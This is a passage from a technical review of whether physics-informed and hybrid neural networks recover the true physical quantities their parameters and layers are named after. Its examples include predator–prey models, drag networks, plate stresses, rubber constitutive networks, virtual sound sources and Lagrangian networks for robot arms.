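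In both experiments physicists already knew the answer, so they could work out the scale. The danger is greater when nobody has measured the quantity. Loman and colleagues analyse the Lotka–Volterra model, in which predators eat prey and both populations rise and fall. If the data cover only the prey, and learned functions describe what eating does to each species, the data determine the predator numbers only up to a scale and a power. For example, training could replace every predator number by its square, double the predators' death rate and adjust the learned functions to match. Populations of 10, 20 and 30 would become 100, 400 and 900, and the predicted prey numbers wouldn't change.

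Adding more physics reduces this freedom. If the modeller also assumes that the predators' gain is proportional to the prey's loss, the power is fixed and only the scale remains free. Networks built on mechanics have a related freedom, since different energy functions can describe the same motion.

A relabelled quantity still rises and falls with the real one, or moves exactly opposite to it, so a high correlation with measurements is weak evidence that its values are right.

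### Missing physics

The simple spring law was correct as far as it went, and the network had only to add to it. When equations leave something out and the model has no such network, a named parameter can drift to make up for it. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A machine turns effort x into work y, and the model is

y = βx,

where β is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction and follows y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). Its efficiency at very low effort is 0.65, but at x = 4 it produces 2.17 instead of 2.60. O'Hagan fitted β to simulated measurements over different ranges of effort, with these results (uncertainty in brackets):

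| Effort in the data | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

Even with unlimited data, the estimate misses the true value of 0.65, and it depends on where the measurements were taken. More data also narrows the model's uncertainty around the wrong value. For efforts between 2 and 6, the true value lies about five standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and about seventeen with 91.

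This is compensation, in which the flexible part of a model makes up for errors or omissions in its physical part. Here β is the only adjustable number, so it does all the compensating. In a hybrid river model, the network that supplies the parameters can compensate, and the model may match the observed flow with parameter values that hydrologists would reject.

Missing physics often leaves a pattern in a model's errors. The straight line fitted to the machine, for example, is too low at small efforts and too high at large ones. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a correction term when the remaining errors follow a smooth pattern like this, so that the physical parameters aren't distorted to make up for the missing physics. But a correction flexible enough to remove the pattern also removes the sign that physics is missing. *When Everyone Can Build a Model*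 points out that a learned term can compensate for mistakes in the equations, and a good fit then no longer tests the equations.

O'Hagan tried such a correction, y = βx + δ(x), with δ a flexible curve. Predictions within the range of the data became accurate and improved with more measurements. The uncertainty about β became much wider and did not shrink with more data, and the estimate still missed the true value. Predictions far outside the range did not improve. For any β, some curve δ matches reality perfectly, as in the spring example.

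### Information that the label doesn't mention

Finally, a named quantity can mislead by carrying information its name doesn't cover, a problem known from image recognition. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes leakage as the concept layer carrying information outside the concepts. Leakage makes the model harder to interpret, and it makes correcting a prediction by changing a concept by hand less reliable.

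Leakage is possible because a node holds a continuous number while its label is only yes or no. Values of 0.91 and 0.94 may both mean "red wing", and later layers can use the difference to tell two species apart. A node labelled "pressure" could leak in the same way. If training keeps it within 1% of a true pressure of 100 kilopascals, it can still vary between 99 and 101, and that variation could encode the distance to the nearest particle. The node would pass an accuracy test even though the predicted force depended on something other than pressure.

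*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the image or its class, and retraining the model. A model that uses only the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on a set of images with ten classes. Any accuracy above that is leakage. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while an existing one leaked strongly because its final layer takes continuous values as input.

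A low leakage score also doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores leakage by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the true concept does. In a single training run of each design, the score was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for the worst of four designs. The best design scored 0.002, but it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so training puts little pressure on the concepts to carry extra information about the class. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the term "bypass" for a connection that lets information go around the concepts. The network g in the spring example is also a bypass, because it takes x directly and can supply the whole force without θ.

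### Measuring more

The simplest remedy is to measure more of the inner quantities. In the Lotka–Volterra model, Loman and colleagues show that data on both species determine all the unknown parameters and functions. Loman and Baker found the same in their model with two substances. When they measured only one, the model with a network fitted that one well but predicted the other wrongly. Measuring both gave accurate curves for both, even with noisier data. A much denser and cleaner record of the first substance would also have been enough here, because the obstacle was practical, not structural.

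More measurements of the same kind won't show how much of an effect belongs to a named term and how much to a network that takes the same input, as with the spring. Measuring under new conditions sometimes helps more than adding data points. In *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026) trained a part-physical, part-neural model of an oscillator on one simulated experiment, then on two with different starting positions but the same total amount of data. With two experiments, the widest confidence interval of any parameter fell from 881% to 278%.

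This remedy assumes that the instrument measures the quantity the model computes. Beven points out that the two may share only a name. A model's soil moisture may be an average over a square several metres wide, while a soil sample gives the moisture at one point. One could train another network to translate between the two, but it may learn a translation that fits the data and is still wrong. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, study when the true translation can be recovered.

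### Restricting the flexible part

A modeller can also give the network less freedom. In *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) train a physical model and a neural correction together and make the correction as small as possible. They prove that, under mild conditions, there is only one such split between physics and network, and they consider this the reason the physical parameters are interpretable.

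Choosing the smallest correction can give a unique but wrong stiffness. For the spring with y = 2x + 0.5x² and data spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 2, the correction with the smallest average square gives θ = 2.75, although the true stiffness is 2. A straight line can imitate part of the curve 0.5x² over that range, so the method assigns that part to the stiffness. With data from −2 to 2, the method would give exactly 2, because the curve is then symmetric and no sloping line can imitate it. The method therefore gives the true value only when the missing physics doesn't resemble the physics already in the model.

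Two experiments in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (Takeishi, 2026) fit this explanation. In a pendulum model, the physical part lacked friction, which depends on velocity and hardly resembles gravity. Keeping the correction small cut the error in the pendulum's frequency from 0.020 to 0.0004, though the prediction error became almost five times larger. In the Duffing oscillator, the physical part lacked both friction and a force proportional to the cube of the position. That cubic force is much more like the force the physical part did contain, which was proportional to the position. With the same method, the parameter estimate was off by 0.187.

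Specific knowledge works better than a general preference for small corrections. In Loman and Baker's example of a substance that promotes its own production, the network could hide a change in the decay rate by adding a straight line to the production curve. If biologists know that production levels off at high concentrations, the added line is impossible, and both the curve and the decay rate become identifiable. Knowing only that production never falls as the concentration rises rules out decay rates below the true one but none above it. Similarly, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, recovered the machine's efficiency only when they made realistic assumptions about the correction. In O'Hagan's version, the correction starts at zero with zero slope and then slopes downwards as effort increases, meaning that friction matters little at first and then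 more and more.

### Preferring robust solutions

Some models combine their physical and neural parts in more complicated ways than adding them, so it is unclear what a small correction would mean. Takeishi's alternative is sharpness-aware training. At each step, the program shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that increases the error, works out how to improve the model from there, and applies that improvement to the original weights. Training then favours solutions whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. The idea is that a wrong physical parameter can fit the data only with a finely tuned network, while the right one makes the network's task easy. Takeishi shifts only the network's weights and not the physical parameter, because an error that barely changes with the parameter is a sign that the data don't determine it.

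A hybrid model of a real wind tunnel used a simple formula that predicted air pressure from fan speed but ignored a hatch in the wall. After ordinary training, the model's one physical parameter was off from its reference value by 0.696, compared with 0.019 after the best version of sharpness-aware training. The prediction errors were 53.1 and 50.9, so predictions alone would hardly have distinguished the two. Sharpness-aware training also reduced the parameter error in the Duffing oscillator to 0.013. It did worse than the small-correction method on the ordinary pendulum, and in a test with images from a tunnel of coloured light it improved the parameters but worsened the predictions.

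Takeishi says the method need not find the correct value, because the assumption that the right parameter leaves the simplest task is a principle, not a fact about nature. He adds that often no correct value exists when the physical model is incomplete. That is true of some parameters, but the real machine's efficiency at low effort is 0.65, whatever the model leaves out.

### Learning from many related systems

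*On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues, 2024) uses meta-learning, which trains one model on many related systems so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. Its main example is a pendulum with friction and a periodic push. The physical part of the model covers only the ideal pendulum, and the neural part has to describe the friction and the push through a few internal numbers. For each pendulum, the model receives several recordings and then has to reproduce another recording of the same pendulum.

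They prove that the neural part's internal numbers are then identifiable up to a linear map, which can rescale and mix them. The proof requires that different internal numbers always produce different recordings and that the training data include enough distinct systems. In their example, the neural part must represent three unknown numbers, each described by two statistics, so they need 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 pendulums. In the experiment, the match between the learned and true numbers rose above 0.85 (1 is perfect) with seven pendulums and levelled off from eight onward.

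Reproducing the data is a poor test, as a comparison with an earlier hybrid model shows. The earlier model reproduced the recordings slightly better than the meta-learned model, with an error of 0.027 against 0.029. But when both predicted the same pendulum from a new starting position, the earlier model's error was 1.74 and the meta-learned model's was 0.069. Where no true values are available, Ye and colleagues suggest using such predictions as a stand-in for identifiability.

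Ye and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the physical parameter. They argue that the model can't freely relabel it because its formula is fixed, but they accept that a powerful network can still overwhelm the formula. That exception is serious, because in the spring example θ can be anything even though the form θx is fixed. In the experiments, the error in the physical parameters fell by more than half for the driven pendulum but only from 0.397 to 0.385 for a simulated double pendulum. Ye and colleagues also say the method applies only when it is known which recordings come from the same system.

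### Keeping only what the data support

Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto make identifiability part of choosing the network. They write a small network into the differential equations as an ordinary formula, so that every weight is a parameter with its own confidence interval. They consider only networks with at least four measurements per adjustable parameter, and rank them by accuracy, size and the width of those intervals. They then remove small, uncertain weights and refit the rest.

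With no physics built in, a conventional network modeling a simulated oscillator had 1,362 parameters, and its errors from a new starting position were 12% and 14% for the two variables. The selected network had 32 parameters and errors of about 4%. In the part-physical version, removing weights narrowed the widest confidence interval from 278% to 84%, which is still too wide to read the estimate as a physical constant.

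Loman and Baker's four test systems were all simulations with known equations. Their confidence intervals describe only the neighbourhood of one solution, so they would miss a quite different solution that fits equally well. Loman and Baker also question whether the weights are the right thing to check, since the data may determine the learned function without determining any of its weights. Readers need intervals on the weights when those weights are meant to be physical constants, but the function matters more when the network stands for an unknown process.

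## Do labelled layers and weights carry the quantities they are named after?

In the most literal version of built-in physics, a specific layer or single weight holds a named physical quantity. Engineers have built such networks for fluids, solids and sound, but the basis for the labels differs. In a network for drag, a simulation supplies the correct inner values during training. In a network for loaded plates, a physical law connects an inner layer to forces that instruments can measure. In networks for rubber and for sound, the labels come from a formula the designers wrote down.

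### Pressure and velocity around a particle

*PhyNet* (Muralidhar, Bu and colleagues, 2020) presents a fuller version of the drag network with named middle layers. The network predicts drag, the force that a moving fluid exerts on each of many suspended solid particles. A detailed simulation can calculate this force by resolving the flow around every particle, but only for up to a few thousand particles. Larger simulations treat the particles as points, so they need a quick rule for estimating the drag.

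PhyNet computes the drag in five steps:

1. The input is 47 numbers: the positions of the 15 nearest particles, the Reynolds number (which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity) and the solid fraction (the share of the volume that particles fill).
2. Ordinary layers of 128 nodes process these inputs.
3. Ten nodes stand for the pressure at ten points on the particle's surface, and ten more for the fluid's velocity there.
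4. A short filter and a pooling step, which keeps only the largest of neighbouring values, condense these twenty numbers. Three nodes then stand for the pressure part of the force in three directions, and three for the shear part, which comes from fluid sliding along the surface.
5. One output node combines the six force components into the drag along the flow.

PhyNet's output node computes a weighted sum of all six pressure and shear components, and training sets the weights, so the node doesn't have to add the components as physics does. The pressure and velocity values also pass through the filter together, so the structure allows the "shear" nodes to depend on pressure.

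The names therefore rest on the training objective, which penalizes errors in the drag and in all 26 inner values. Another term compares the average predicted pressure and velocity with the simulated averages for each of 16 combinations of Reynolds number and solid fraction. Muralidhar and colleagues call this term physics-guided, but it only adds more simulation output and contains no physical law.

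The team trained on 55% of the data set's 5,824 particles. PhyNet's average error was 12.6% of the mean drag, compared with 16.7% for an ordinary network. The team reports an average gain of 8.46% over the competing models on a score that summarises the whole distribution of errors. Some of this gain may have little to do with the named path from pressure to drag, because PhyNet learned from 27 numbers per particle and the ordinary network from one. A variant of PhyNet without the sideways force components had an error of 14.1%, so including them helped, even though they contribute nothing to the drag along the flow.

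The team checked the inner values in two ways. One check used the ratio of pressure force to shear force, which should rise with the Reynolds number. In 14 of the 16 settings, PhyNet's ratio was within 14% of the simulated one, and the team describes the two sets of ratios as almost identical. But the two exceptions are large, and both occur at the lowest solid fraction, 0.1:

| Reynolds number | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
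|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure/shear ratio, simulation | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.68 |
| Pressure/shear ratio, PhyNet | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 1.47 |

At a Reynolds number of 100, pressure contributes more than shear in the simulation but less than shear in the network. The network's ratio of pressure to shear also falls as the Reynolds number rises from 10 to 50, when it should rise. The training data contain fewer particles at low solid fractions, which may explain the errors. Yet PhyNet's drag predictions improved especially strongly on the ordinary network's at these low solid fractions, so better drag predictions didn't require a correct split between pressure and shear. The example also supports the claim that named quantities help with diagnosis, because a fluid engineer would notice the ratio moving the wrong way, and an ordinary network has no such ratio to check.

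The other check compared the distributions of predicted and simulated pressures. In the simulation, these distributions form groups that depend on the solid fraction. The network's predictions formed similar groups only when training included the term for averages. Without that term, Muralidhar and colleagues found no similarity to the simulated distributions, even though the objective still penalized the error in every pressure value. Supervising a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate.

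Both checks pool many particles, so they don't show whether the pressure is right around any one of them. Comparing pressures particle by particle would be easy, because the simulation also supplies them for the particles left out of training.

### Stresses that nobody measured

Engineers can't always train an inner layer against measurements. They can measure the forces on the edge of a plate and how far each point moves, but not the stress inside it. In *Identification of State Functions by Physically-Guided Neural Networks with Physically-Meaningful Internal Layers*, Ayensa-Jiménez, Doweidar and colleagues (2020) therefore reserve layers for such unmeasured quantities and use physical equations to define what those layers represent. They call this design a physically guided neural network with internal variables.

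Ayensa-Jiménez, Orera-Echeverría and Doblaré (2024), in *Predicting and explaining nonlinear material response using deep physically guided neural networks*, apply the idea to a plate of 16 by 20 centimetres with loads pressing on its edges. The model consists of two networks with a fixed formula between them:

edge forces → network 1 → displacements → fixed formula → strain → network 2 → stress

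Strain measures local deformation and follows exactly from the displacements, so this step is built-in physics. Network 2 is the material law, which takes the three strain components at one place and returns the three stress components there. The same network is used for every part of the plate. Training compares only the displacements with data, and a physics term penalizes stresses that do not balance inside the plate or do not match the applied forces at the edges.

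A bar shows how force balance can give the stress layer a meaning. If a 10-newton force pulls a bar with a cross-section of 2 square centimetres, the forces balance only if the stress is 5 newtons per square centimetre everywhere along it. Balance inside the bar would also hold if every stress were doubled, so the known force at the ends fixes the scale. The layer therefore cannot store a rescaled and shifted version of the stress, as the relativity network did when it stored the spacetime interval as 88 s² − 60. A plate is harder because each point has three stress components but only two balance equations. The missing information has to come from assuming that the same material law holds at every point and under every load.

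This design qualifies Meskhidze's conclusion that a physics penalty doesn't make a network more interpretable. The designers set aside a layer for the stress and applied the penalty to it, and without the penalty the layer's values would be arbitrary.

The team tested the method on simulated plates, where they knew the true law, and it predicted stress well even though the training data contained no stresses. They used 1,000 load cases for a linear material, and 10,000 each for one that softens and one that hardens as it deforms. The stress errors were 3.2%, 2.1% and 4.5% respectively. When the team gave network 2 a range of strains in one direction, the resulting stress curve differed from the true one by 3.0% for the linear material, 1.0% for the softening one and 5.9% for the hardening one.

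The weak point appeared when the team replaced network 2 with a matrix of stiffnesses for the linear material:

| Stiffness (pascals) | True value | Learned, general matrix | Learned, same properties in all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along each axis | 1,099 | 1,099 | 1,098 |
| Coupling between the axes | 330 | 330 | 331 |
| Shear | 769 | 511 | 767 |

With the general matrix, two of the stiffnesses are almost exact, but the shear stiffness is 34% too low. Ayensa-Jiménez and colleagues explain that the loads produced few states of strong shear, so the data constrained this number only weakly. An engineer could notice the error without knowing the true value, because if a material has the same properties in all directions, its shear stiffness in this matrix must equal the first number minus the second, which gives 769. Once the team built in that assumption, the shear stiffness came out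 right, because the well-measured directions now determined it. The assumption would give a wrong value for a material whose properties differ between directions.

A test on a rubber-like material showed a milder form of the same problem. The true law has three terms, each with a stiffness and an exponent. The first two terms nearly cancel, with stiffnesses of 281 and −280 pascals and exponents of 1.66 and 1.61. The learned exponents were 1.53 and 1.47, 8 to 9% too low, yet the learned stress curves stayed within 3% of the true ones. The initial shear stiffness, which is half the sum of each term's stiffness times its exponent, is about 14 pascals for both the true and the learned parameters. The data determine this combination much better than the individual stiffnesses and exponents.

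### Weights with units of stiffness

The constitutive neural network of Linka and Kuhl needs no supervised layers or penalty, because its weights get their units from the built-in formulas for rubber. Whether the weights' values describe the rubber depends on the data.

They first trained the network on one experiment, in which a strip of rubber at 20 °C was pulled in one direction. Six networks trained from different random weights fitted the measurements about equally well but used different terms. One described the rubber with (I₁ − 3)² and (I₂ − 3), where I₁ and I₂ measure deformation. Another used (I₁ − 3) and two exponential terms in I₂. The weights of one network therefore couldn't be read as properties of the rubber, because another run would have given different properties.

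Linka and Kuhl then trained on three experiments at once: pulling in one direction, pulling equally in two directions, and stretching a wide strip whose width can't change. The network now converged to the same weights from every start. For rubber at 20 °C the energy was

ψ = ½ μ₁ (I₁ − 3) + ½ (a₁/b₁) [exp(b₁(I₁ − 3)) − 1] + ½ (a₂/b₂) [exp(b₂(I₂ − 3)) − 1],

with μ₁ = 0.2370, a₁ = 0.0582 and a₂ = 0.0013 megapascals. The fit to each experiment became slightly worse, since one formula had to describe all three.

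Even these repeatable weights can differ from the quantities they are named after. Linka and Kuhl call μ₁ the shear modulus, a name that fits a formula with only the μ₁ term. The formula that training selected also has two exponential terms, which add stiffnesses a₁ and a₂ at small deformations. The shear modulus that a laboratory would measure at small deformations is therefore μ₁ + a₁ + a₂, or 0.2965 megapascals, and μ₁ alone is 20% too low.

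A model with two terms, ψ = w₁(I₁ − 3) + w₅(I₂ − 3), shows why extra experiments help. McCulloch, St. Pierre and colleagues (2023), in *On sparse regression, Lp-regularization and automated model discovery*, give its stresses:

simple shear by an amount γ: stress = 2γ (w₁ + w₅)

pulling to λ times the original length: stress = 2(λ − 1/λ²)(w₁ + w₅/λ)

Shear measurements, however many there are, determine only the sum of the two weights. Pulling separates them, but only if the stretch is large. If one material has w₁ = 1 kilopascal and w₅ = 0, and another has these values reversed, their stresses at twice the original length are 3.5 and 1.75 kilopascals. At a stretch of 10% the stresses are 0.547 and 0.497 kilopascals, only 9% apart, and experimental noise can easily hide this difference. Tests on soft tissue often stay in this range. The human brain samples that McCulloch and colleagues used,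 for example, were stretched by no more than 10%.

When several terms fit about equally well, researchers usually add a penalty that favours few terms:

loss = error on the data + α × (sum of |weight|ᵖ).

The factor α sets the strength of the penalty and p its shape. With p = 2 the weights shrink but rarely reach zero. With p = 1 some weights become exactly zero, and the remaining ones shrink too. With p below 1 the penalty pushes more strongly towards few terms, but the loss can have several separate minima. With p = 0 the penalty counts the terms, so the remaining weights keep their best-fitting values. However, the program then has to compare the combinations of terms, and an eight-term network has 256 of them.

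McCulloch and colleagues tried these penalties on simulated data with a known answer, w₁ = w₅ = 1. Without a penalty, the fit recovered both weights. A strong penalty with p of 1 or less removed w₅, although its term was real. With p below 1, the loss had two minima, each missing one of the two terms, so the starting weights can determine which real term disappears.

The same two-term model fitted the brain measurements best with w₁ = 0 and w₅ = 0.84 kilopascals. Strong penalties with p below 1 lowered w₅ to 0.59, 0.49 or zero, and those with p of 1 or more made w₁ positive again. McCulloch and colleagues chose strong penalties to show the danger, and milder ones do less harm. Still, w₅, which has a unit of stiffness, changed by more than 40% in some fits to the same measurements.

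In the full eight-term network with p = 1, the brain model shrank from four terms to three and then to one as α increased. At a shear of 0.2, the four-term formula gives a stress of 0.48 kilopascals and the one-term formula gives 0.33. All three formulas contain only I₂, so the data support this tissue's dependence on I₂ more firmly than they support any single weight.

McCulloch and colleagues also examined a network whose terms have fixed exponents. Its stress is a linear function of the weights, so in theory the fit has a single best solution. But many of the terms have nearly the same shape over the tested range, so the error hardly changes when one weight grows and another shrinks. With noisy data, many other solutions would fit almost as well as the best one.

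Later work has also found that the result depends on the penalty. *Sparse Constitutive Neural Networks for Hyperelasticity* (2026) tested a network on a material with a known energy, using three penalty strengths and three training runs for each. The strength significantly influenced which material model the network produced. *A generalized dual potential for inelastic Constitutive Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), which treats materials that don't simply spring back, uses penalties partly so that the result can count as a "unique" material model. A penalty can make training return to one answer, but that uniqueness then comes partly from the designer's preference for short formulas.

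*Discovering uncertainty* at least makes the choice explicit. It trains with many strengths and keeps the model with the fewest terms whose score on test data is within a fixed margin of the best. It also replaces the weights with probability distributions that can be correlated. For eight terms, this raises the number of parameters from 16 to 52, which makes a short formula harder to find, but the correlations can show that two stiffnesses trade off against each other.

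Testing a specimen with an irregular shape addresses the cause more directly, because one pull produces many kinds of deformation in it at once. *CANN-EUCLID* (2026) trains constitutive networks on measurements of the whole deformation field, without stress data. Ayensa-Jiménez and colleagues point out that such methods need a shape and loads that produce enough variety of deformation within the one specimen.

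### Sound sources that need not exist

Bi and Abhayapala's network of virtual point sources has the strongest guarantee of the four, because its predictions satisfy the wave equation everywhere except at the sources. The sources therefore have to stay outside the region where the network predicts the sound, and training starts with them there. Bi and Abhayapala describe the method as fully interpretable in physics.

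In a simulated room, 75 microphones stood around a circle of one metre radius, and the network had to reconstruct the sound inside. Its error was about 8% of the sound pressure at 100 hertz and about 22% at 2,000 hertz. An ordinary network with a physics penalty did much worse, and above 1,100 hertz its error was as large as the sound itself. The virtual sources also reconstructed the sound well some way beyond the circle.

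None of these scores measures whether the source positions are right, and they needn't be. Different arrangements of sources outside a source-free region can produce the same sound inside it. For example, a ring of loudspeakers can reproduce, inside the ring, the sound of a singer standing outside it. The ambiguity is the same as with the solid and hollow asteroids, except that here the sources surround the region where the sound is measured.

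Two details of the experiment suggest that the virtual sources were not the real ones. Bi and Abhayapala used far more virtual sources at high frequencies than at low ones, although the room had the same five real sources throughout. They also trained the virtual sources' positions separately for each frequency, although a real loudspeaker is in the same place at every frequency.

Reflections complicate the comparison because a reflecting wall acts like a mirror, and the simulation models it by adding an apparent source behind the wall for each real one. With four reflecting walls, the five real sources have twenty first reflections, and repeated reflections add more. A virtual source outside the room could therefore be correct if it lay at one of these mirror positions. The simulation contains the complete list of real and mirror sources, so anyone could compare the learned positions with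 that list.

The wave equation constrains the sound but not the list of sources, whereas for the plate, the balance of forces constrains the stress layer itself.

### What stands behind a name

Supervision is the most direct way to give a layer its meaning, but it works only for quantities that someone can already calculate or measure. Anyone who can train PhyNet has a simulation that provides the pressures, so the pressure layer adds little knowledge about the fluid. The layer is mainly useful for showing how the network reached its drag prediction, which it can do only if the later layers calculate drag from the pressures in a physically correct way. Because the weights after the named layers are trainable, whether they do so remains to be tested.

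A constraint can produce values that no instrument measures, which makes it more useful but its results harder to check. On a real plate, nobody could compare the stress layer's output with the true stresses. An engineer could still check whether the results violate known relations, such as the one between the three stiffnesses, and which kinds of deformation the loads produced. A low error on the displacements doesn't show that a stiffness is correct if the loads never tested it.

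When a layer or weight gets its name only from the designer's formula, its unit is right from the start, but its value may be arbitrary. More data can make the value less arbitrary. The rubber network's weights varied from run to run when it was trained on one experiment and became repeatable with three, although the architecture was the same. A similar test for the sound network would be to train one set of source positions for all frequencies at once. If the fit stayed good and the learned positions matched those of the real sources and their mirror images, the biases could reasonably be called positions of sources in the room.

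## Do networks built on mechanics recover the true energies, masses and forces?

In the loaded plate, the balance of forces gave the stress layer its physical meaning. Networks built on classical mechanics use a stronger constraint, because a single energy function determines every force and acceleration. The Hamiltonian network of Greydanus and colleagues learns this function, H, and conserves it whatever its weights. Whether H is the system's real energy, in joules, depends on the training data.

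### From an energy to a motion

A Hamiltonian network needs momenta as input. Momentum is mass times velocity, so anyone who can supply it already knows something about the masses. Lagrangian networks use velocities instead, which a robot can work out from its position sensors. They learn a function L(q, q̇) of the positions q and velocities q̇, normally kinetic minus potential energy. The Euler–Lagrange equation turns it into motion:

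d/dt (∂L/∂q̇) − ∂L/∂q = τ

Here τ is the applied force, or the applied torque if q is the angle of a joint. For a ball of mass m at height h, L = ½mḣ² − mgh. The equation then becomes mḧ + mg = τ, so the ball accelerates downwards at g when no force is applied.

Some designs use one network for the whole of L. Lutter, Ritter and Peters (2019), in *Deep Lagrangian Networks*, fixed more of its form in advance, with robot arms in mind:

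L = ½ q̇ᵀ M(q) q̇ − V(q)

M is the inertia matrix, which relates the accelerations of the joints to the torques they take, and V is the potential energy. Their first model had a shared network for M and the gravity torque. The later one of Lutter and Peters (2021), in *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models*, has one network for M and another for V. Putting this L into the Euler–Lagrange equation gives

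τ = M(q) q̈ + c(q, q̇) + ∂V/∂q.

The first term is the inertial torque and the last is the gravity torque. The middle term collects the Coriolis and centrifugal torques, which moving joints exert on one another. The network computes it from M, so it needs no separate weights. For example, for a single joint whose inertia changes with its angle, c = ½ M′(q) q̇². The network builds M as a triangular matrix times its own transpose, with a small positive number added on the diagonal, so the kinetic energy of a moving arm is always positive.

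Training compares the predicted total torque with the measured total. For the later model, it also compares accelerations, found by solving the same equation for q̈. Neither model is trained on separate measurements of the three parts of the torque.

### Splitting a torque into three

Lutter, Ritter and Peters first tested the split into inertial, Coriolis and gravity torques on a simulated two-joint arm that drew letters. They plotted the learned torques over the true ones for the letters a, d and e, and the curves almost coincide. They did not report numerical errors for the separate torques.

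The table shows Lutter and Peters's results for a simulated two-link pendulum. The models were trained on 2,500 samples from drawn letters and tested on letters that were not in the training data. The numbers are normalised squared errors, in millionths.

| Model | Total torque | Inertial part | Coriolis part | Gravity part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, separate M and V | 0.077 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.20 |
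| Lagrangian, single network | 0.099 | 0.094 | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| Hamiltonian, separate M and V | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.55 | 0.025 |
| Hamiltonian, single network | 0.055 | 50 | 720 | 0.084 |
| Ordinary network | 2.2 | 4.2 | 55 | 0.92 |

The two designs with separate M and V recovered all three parts almost perfectly, but the Hamiltonian network with a single output did not. It predicted the total torque 40 times better than the ordinary network, but the inertial and Coriolis parts about twelve times worse. It represents the inertia only as the curvature of its output, a second derivative, which is easy to get wrong. The spread of the errors is several times their average, so small differences in the table mean little, but these differences are large.

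The last row is more surprising, because an ordinary network has no separate terms for gravity, inertia and Coriolis torque. Lutter and Peters obtained them by choosing the network's inputs. If a network predicts torque from position, velocity and acceleration, its output at zero velocity and acceleration is its estimate of the gravity torque. Suppose it gives 5 newton-metres for a resting joint, and 9 when the same joint starts to accelerate at 2 radians per second squared. The inertia is then (9 − 5)/2 = 2 kilogram square metres. Setting only the acceleration to zero and subtracting the gravity torque gives the Coriolis part.

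The torque, as a function of position, velocity and acceleration, therefore determines the three parts, so any model that gets this function right everywhere also gets the split right. Naming M and V in the architecture makes the parts easier to read and, in this test, far more accurate, but an engineer could also have extracted them from a model that doesn't name M and V.

The simulated pendulum had ideal measurements and no friction to complicate the split. Real machines are harder to check because nobody knows their true energies, masses and forces. On a robot arm driven by cables, which stretch and go slack, the ordinary network followed the movements used in training better than the Lagrangian network did. The Lagrangian network could not describe the cables because it can only represent rigid links.

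One hardware experiment did test the learned energy. It used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to swing up a free pendulum at its end. The controller drives the motor according to the difference between the present energy and the energy of the upright position. It succeeded with the learned energy but failed with a conventional model whose masses Lutter and Peters had fitted to the same kind of data, because the fit made the masses too small. This is good evidence that the learned energy was useful, but weaker evidence that it was right in joules, because doubling every energy has the same effect as doubling the controller's strength.

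Friction creates another risk because designers have to model it in addition to the energies. Lutter and Peters warn that if the friction model is a flexible network, it can produce the whole prediction and leave the two energies unused. They recommend penalizing the size of its contribution, much as Yin and colleagues did with their neural correction.

### What the data can determine

Data that cover a connected region of positions and momenta determine a Hamiltonian network's energy function H up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the motion. But this requires true momenta. If the network is trained on velocities instead, for a body of constant mass m, it learns H/m, the energy per kilogram.

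A Lagrangian L leaves more undetermined. Adding a constant β changes no derivative, and multiplying L by a nonzero number α multiplies the left side of the Euler–Lagrange equation by α. If no external force acts on the system, the right side is zero, so αL + β predicts the same motion as L. If a torque τ is applied, αL requires a torque of ατ, which contradicts the measurement unless α = 1. Both papers on Deep Lagrangian Networks describe αL + β as a general freedom and use a penalty on the weights to settle it, but measured torques already determine α.

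Adding the total time derivative of any function F(q) to the Lagrangian also leaves the equations of motion unchanged. For a single coordinate, this derivative is F′(q) q̇. It adds F″(q) q̇ to both terms of the Euler–Lagrange equation, and the additions cancel when the second term is subtracted from the first. A Lagrangian of the form ½ q̇ᵀMq̇ − V rules out this change because it has no term proportional to velocity. With that form, and with torques measured over enough different positions and accelerations, only the constant in V is undetermined.

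Without torques, even the fixed form can mislead. Take two identical carts on separate springs, with positions x and y, each accelerating at minus its own position. They never touch. The natural Lagrangian is ½(ẋ² + ẏ²) − ½(x² + y²), but adding ½ẋẏ − ½xy gives exactly the same motion. The new equations are

(ẍ + x) + ½(ÿ + y) = 0 and (ÿ + y) + ½(ẍ + x) = 0,

and they hold together only if both brackets are zero. The second Lagrangian has an inertia matrix with 0.5 off the diagonal, as if accelerating one cart dragged on the other. Pushing one cart and watching the other would reveal the error. Watching them oscillate never would.

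### A pendulum of one or two kilograms

For a weight of mass m on a light rod of length l, with θ the angle from the vertical, the equation of motion is

m l² θ̈ + m g l sin θ = τ.

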